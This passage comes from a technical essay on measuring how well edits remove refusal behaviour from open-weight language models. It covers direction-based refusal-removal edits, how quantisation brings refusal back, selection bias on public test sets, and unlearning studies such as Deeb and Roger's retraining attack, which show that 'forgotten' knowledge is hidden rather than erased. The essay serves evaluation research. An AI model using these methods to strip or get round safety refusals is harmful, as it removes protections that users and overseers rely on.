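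| 4-bit, chat conversations | 87% | 16% | 71 points |
| 4-bit, harmful requests from a separate source | 89% | 12% | 77 points |

The quantiser has to run each corpus through the original and edited models separately. Using two random samples from each of the three corpora, to allow for variation between samples, gives 12 quantised models. Running 400 prompts through these and the two full-precision models produces 5,600 replies.

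A publisher who uses this table to choose the copy with 12% refusal, and then reports that figure, has turned the final test prompts into tuning prompts, because they helped to choose the corpus. Suppose the three corpora are equally good, each leaving 20% refusal, and the test has 100 prompts. By the earlier formula, the lowest of the three scores would average about 16.6% with independent errors, or 18.3% with errors correlated at 0.75. This bias is smaller than in a search over 100 edits, but it adds to any bias from that search if both used the same prompts. Someone who wants to show that quantisation restores refusal could create the opposite bias by picking the corpus with the highest score.

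The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the corpus in advance or choosing it with the tuning prompts, then running the final test once on the copy made with that corpus. Comparing corpora on the final test is also fair if the evaluator reports the score for every corpus and doesn't present the best one as the result. If people already use a particular quantised file, the evaluator should test that file, whichever corpus its maker used. There may be many such files. The page for the full-size R1 1776 lists 12 quantised versions, and a result for one doesn't establish how often the others refuse.

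## What a held-out result shows about removal

As described earlier, low residual refusal can support a narrow claim about similar prompts or a broader one about refusal in general. The table divides the broader claim in two, adds a claim about the mechanism behind refusal, and lists what each one needs and what would refute it:

| Claim | What the evaluator must hold out | Result that would refute it |
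|---|---|---|
| The edited model refuses less on prompts of this kind | Prompts from the same population, kept out of fitting, tuning, calibration and scoring | On fresh prompts of this kind, it refuses about as often as the original |
| It refuses less on other kinds of prompts | Whole sources and topics | On a new source or topic, it refuses about as often as the original |
| It refuses less however people phrase the request | Languages, formats and templates, applied to held-out requests | Refusal returns when the same requests are reworded |
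| The edit removed the mechanism behind refusal | Any further training that could itself teach refusal | Refusal returns after a change that could not have taught it |

The source of the prompts mattered for OLMo as well as for Gemma. After direction-based edits, the newer of Young's two OLMo models kept 45.2 points more refusal than the older one on the public benchmarks, but only 4.8 points more on malicious-code requests, where many edited models refused nothing. Testing more prompts and phrasings can extend the first three claims step by step, but it can't establish the last one.

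### Removal and suppression

Suppose two edited models refuse none of the final test prompts. In one, the edit destroyed the computation that led to refusal. In the other, that computation still runs, but the edit blocks its effect on the reply. If the two models give the same replies, no judge and no number of new prompts can distinguish them. New prompts reveal the surviving computation only when the block is incomplete, for example when an unusual phrasing gets around it.

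Refusal can fall even when the weights haven't changed and still contain whatever produced it. When Zhao and colleagues left out the special markers that a chat template adds after the user's message, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in a Llama 3 model and from 98.0% to 81.3% in a Qwen2 model.

Unlearning researchers have studied this problem more closely than refusal researchers have. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes suppressed output, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, in which the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. Passing a wider range of tests does not always show which of the three has happened. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), 4-bit quantisation and changes made while the model ran did not restore unlearned knowledge, but further training did.

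### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The clearest test of the difference comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They start from a strict definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a method that really removes the date would leave the same weights, apart from the random variation in any training. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning, then

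*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
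5. Test it on V.

Retraining on T should undo a general tendency to withhold such facts. If accuracy on V then rises, the answers must already have been in the weights, because T did not contain them. For example, T might include the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), and V might include the year Pac-Man came out (1980).

This inference fails if the facts are related, since training on T could then teach the model the answers to V. One of the four datasets came from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions and near-duplicates from its biology and cybersecurity parts, using a search by meaning so strict that it cut 3,260 questions to 785. For a dataset of invented people with random birth years, they checked independence directly by taking a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and training it on T. Its best accuracy on V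 was 31.2%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and a single score on 157 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the model learned little or nothing about V from T.

Each dataset had 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger tried three methods: gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the facts to forget and lowers it on other text; RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on the targeted text; and training on wrong answers. They reported

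recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removed it. Deeb and Roger chose the attack's learning rate and training length by accuracy on V, so V was tuning data for the attack, which raises the recovery rate slightly. This can't explain why accuracy rose from a low level to nearly its original level.

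Recovery was lower for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught to the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give about 25%. An earlier version of the study had found high recovery here too, but its dataset accidentally listed some names twice with different birthdays. The result changed after a peer reviewer asked about duplicates and Deeb and Roger replaced them.

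The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to erase. A commenter in a discussion of the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, suggests instead that the model memorises random birthdays in isolation, so retraining on some can't revive the others. The reply is that the exact years of historical events also seem isolated, yet the model recovered those about as well as the other pretrained facts. The question is unsettled, but a method's success at removing newly taught facts is poor evidence that it can remove facts learned in pretraining.

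Recovering information after an edit shows that it remained in the model, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence that it was removed. Deeb and Roger checked that their attack could find well-hidden facts by building a model that certainly contained them. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of those birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They still expect the attack could fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

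### What later tests found

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test with newer methods. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions, which the original model answered correctly 57.6% of the time. The last column compares each score with the original model's after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing.

| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of original accuracy | Share of original accuracy above guessing |
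|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 95% | 91% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 97% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking with two additions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 55% | 20% |

Before retraining, the three methods look almost equally good. Retraining undoes two of them and barely affects the third, which targets parts of the activations that vary little between texts. The last two columns also show why the recovery rate needs a correction for guessing. A model with no knowledge would score most of the 55%, so that figure doesn't mean the removal half failed.

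Other work confirms that knowledge often returns. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on 10% of the forgotten items raised accuracy on the rest from 0% to more than 60% in the worst case, though the rest may not have been independent of the retraining items. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) mostly avoids this problem, because fine-tuning on a different subject, such as cybersecurity, recovered forgotten knowledge in biology. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks whose weights researchers can interpret directly. It found that unrelated training moved the weights along the line of the original erasure, which random drift would not explain well.

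Researchers mainly disagree about whether retraining reveals knowledge the model still had or teaches it that knowledge again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a model on questions from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. TOFU came out after the model, so the model could not have known any of the answers, yet its accuracy on held-out TOFU questions rose substantially. The questions must share patterns that help with guessing, so a rise in accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the facts survived the edit.

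Prompts can supply answers too. One attack puts 100 optimised tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, those tokens can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the prompt could hold those answers. Feng and colleagues optimised such a prompt on a copy of a model that had been overfitted to the test questions. The prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible and report how much they allow.

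They also found that the result depended on the answer format. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained the original model's accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter, but those unlearned with NPO did not regain it when scored by the probability of the answer's text.

These objections weaken the evidence from small recoveries more than from large ones. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case in which fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forgotten data raised accuracy on the forgotten biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The model could hardly have learned that many answers from five examples.

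A reference model that never learned the facts can separate the two explanations. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned models on some TOFU authors and tested them on others, then gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the forgotten authors. They counted only recovery beyond that model's gain. They also examined the internals of 398 public unlearned models on questions where the model did not give the forgotten name. In 85% of the models, the name was more accessible in the middle layers than in the reference model. This measure helped predict which models would recover, but not which facts they would recover.

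Accuracy on the forgotten material can also recover because retraining partly repairs a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that gradient ascent had ruined. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 points and its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%. The evaluator therefore needs to measure general ability before and after retraining as well.

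### What carries over to refusal

The central step of Deeb and Roger's test requires two sets of data that are independent, meaning that retraining on one can't teach the model the other. Facts such as dates meet this requirement because learning one date doesn't teach another. Refusal is a disposition, and a hundred examples of it can teach a model to refuse requests it has never seen, so no split of refusal prompts produces independent halves. If someone retrains an edited model on refusals and it starts refusing again, the old mechanism may have returned or the model may have learned a new one.

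The reference model in Song and colleagues' design helps here. Suppose an edited model and a similar model that never had refusal training both refuse 10% of the final test prompts. After both are trained on the same 50 examples, the edited model refuses 70%. If the reference model refuses 65%, the examples account for nearly all of the change. If it refuses only 20%, the edited model probably kept much of its old mechanism. A fair reference is hard to find, because a model straight from pretraining also lacks chat training and was trained on web text that includes refusals.

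Another option is to train the edited model on harmless conversations that contain no refusals. If the model then refuses harmful requests clearly more often, it is unlikely to have learned this from the conversations. The evaluator should also check that the model hasn't just recovered from damage, since a model that produced broken text may go back to producing coherent refusals. If refusal stays low, that is only weak evidence of removal, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

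Rounding also adds no examples of refusal, so the censorship that returned in the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 is stronger evidence of suppression than the same change after retraining on refusals would have been. When refusal doesn't return at lower precision, as in the edited Qwen3-4B, the edit may still have suppressed it rather than removed it.

A claim about the mechanism must also specify which part the edit removed. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates features that represent harm from later ones tied more directly to refusing, and suppressing the later features blocks the influence of the earlier ones. Researchers could use activations to test the claim that an edit blocks the step from recognising harm to refusing, but "the edit removed the refusal mechanism" is too vague to test.

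Many users don't need to know whether the edit removed refusal or suppressed it. Someone who runs a fixed model file and wants to know how often it refuses can rely on the held-out rate in either case. The difference matters to people who will fine-tune or quantise the model again.

### Wear of public test sets

A public test set becomes less useful as held-out data when people choose edits by their scores on it. Young, for example, published most of the edited models along with their scores on the final test. Young's search did not use those scores, but anyone who downloads the model with the lowest refusal score and quotes that score has used the test's 972 prompts for tuning.

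The same effect occurs across a field. Suppose 20 developers each publish an edit that leaves a true refusal rate of 10%, and all the edits are scored on the same 100 prompts. If the errors in those scores have a correlation of 0.75, then by the earlier formula the best published score would average about 7%. If others then adapt that edit and keep only changes that lower the public score, some of the next improvement will also be luck, even though no single developer ran a large search.

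Developers can also fit an edit to the test on purpose. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) compared ways of choosing the text that a model should forget. Choosing it with knowledge of the evaluation suppressed the tested songs and books almost completely, but also damaged other content. Simple text searches often gave weak suppression. Song and colleagues found a worse problem with their internal measure of access, which had been informative when nobody optimised for it. When they trained models directly to lower the score, it fell, but the models recovered more knowledge after retraining, so the lower score was misleading.

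Fresh or private prompts avoid this problem but have drawbacks. Other researchers can't check private prompts for overlap, question the labels or repeat the test, and must trust that the owner reported every run. Fresh prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different years aren't comparable unless someone reruns the old models on the new prompts.

An evaluator can keep part of both advantages by writing one pool of prompts, dividing it at random, and publishing only half. At first, both halves should give similar scores. If later edits refuse much less on the public half while the original model refuses equally on both, the public half no longer shows how edits behave on unseen prompts. With 200 prompts in each half and refusal near 10%, the gap for one edit has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences will go unnoticed. The evaluator can also publish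 a hash of the private file at the start and release the prompts when retiring them, so that others can check the old results. Open weights make it easier to keep the prompts private, because the evaluator can run the model locally without sending them to its developer.

### Rewriting "refusals removed"

A model page that says only "refusals removed" gives readers nothing to check. For one of Young's edits, a precise version would be:

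In one run of a 100-trial search, a direction-based edit lowered Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate from 89.9% to 14.0% (95% interval 12.0% to 16.3%) on 972 harmful prompts from four public benchmarks and a bank of malicious-code requests. The prompts used to fit and tune the edit came from another dataset, but 44 of the 972 test prompts matched prompts in that dataset. WildGuard labelled the replies. The original and edited models both ran in bf16, without quantisation or a calibration corpus.

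The verb in the sentence is "lowered" because the test measured a rate, not the loss of a mechanism. The interval accounts for the sampling of prompts but not for variation between runs. A reader who doubts WildGuard's labels or wants to exclude the 44 matches knows what to ask for.

For the 4-bit copy in the four-cell test, with its invented figures and 400 prompts, the claim would read:

The 4-bit edited model refused 22% of the 400 final test prompts (95% interval 18.2% to 26.3%), and the 4-bit original refused 84%, according to the same judge. None of these prompts appeared in the fitting, tuning or calibration data. The quantiser calibrated both models on the same sample of web text, whose release and file hash are listed below.
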